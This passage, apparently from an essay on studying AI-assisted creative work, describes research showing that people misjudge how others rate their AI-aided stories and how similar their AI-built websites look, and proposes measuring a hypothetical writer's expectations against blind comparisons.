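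People are also poor judges of how others will see their work. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, readers rated stories higher when the writers had been offered AI ideas, but the writers' ratings of their own stories did not differ significantly between the two groups. Writers who thought their stories less creative were no more likely to have used the AI.

People also cannot see how much their work resembles everyone else's. Boussioux and colleagues studied 73 websites that graduate students had built with Lovable, a tool that turns written instructions into a site. Each student worked for a different business and could earn marks for avoiding "generic AI aesthetics". In one computer analysis, 88 per cent of the sites fell into six visual groups, though other settings gave between three and 12 groups. Among the 58 students who completed a survey, satisfaction, perceived quality and the feeling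 of control had no detectable relationship with how unusual a site looked. In nine recorded sessions, students mentioned originality in 3.4 per cent of their 440 spoken judgements.

The study had no comparison group working without AI, so it does not show that Lovable made the sites alike. A café owner might also reasonably be happy with an ordinary-looking site. But a student who saw only her own site could not know how closely it resembled the other 72, and researchers could not learn this from her satisfaction either.

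Researchers could therefore ask Marta for her goals and expectations before she starts, and get other evidence about the results from readers, who can rate the story's quality, and from software, which can record what she kept. To check her expectations against her own taste, they could show her unlabeled pairs of openings, one by the chatbot and one by a person she doesn't know. If she expected to prefer the chatbot's opening in eight pairs out of ten but picks it in four, she overrated the chatbot by her own standard. She might still be right to use it for the school newsletter, where she needs a decent opening quickly.
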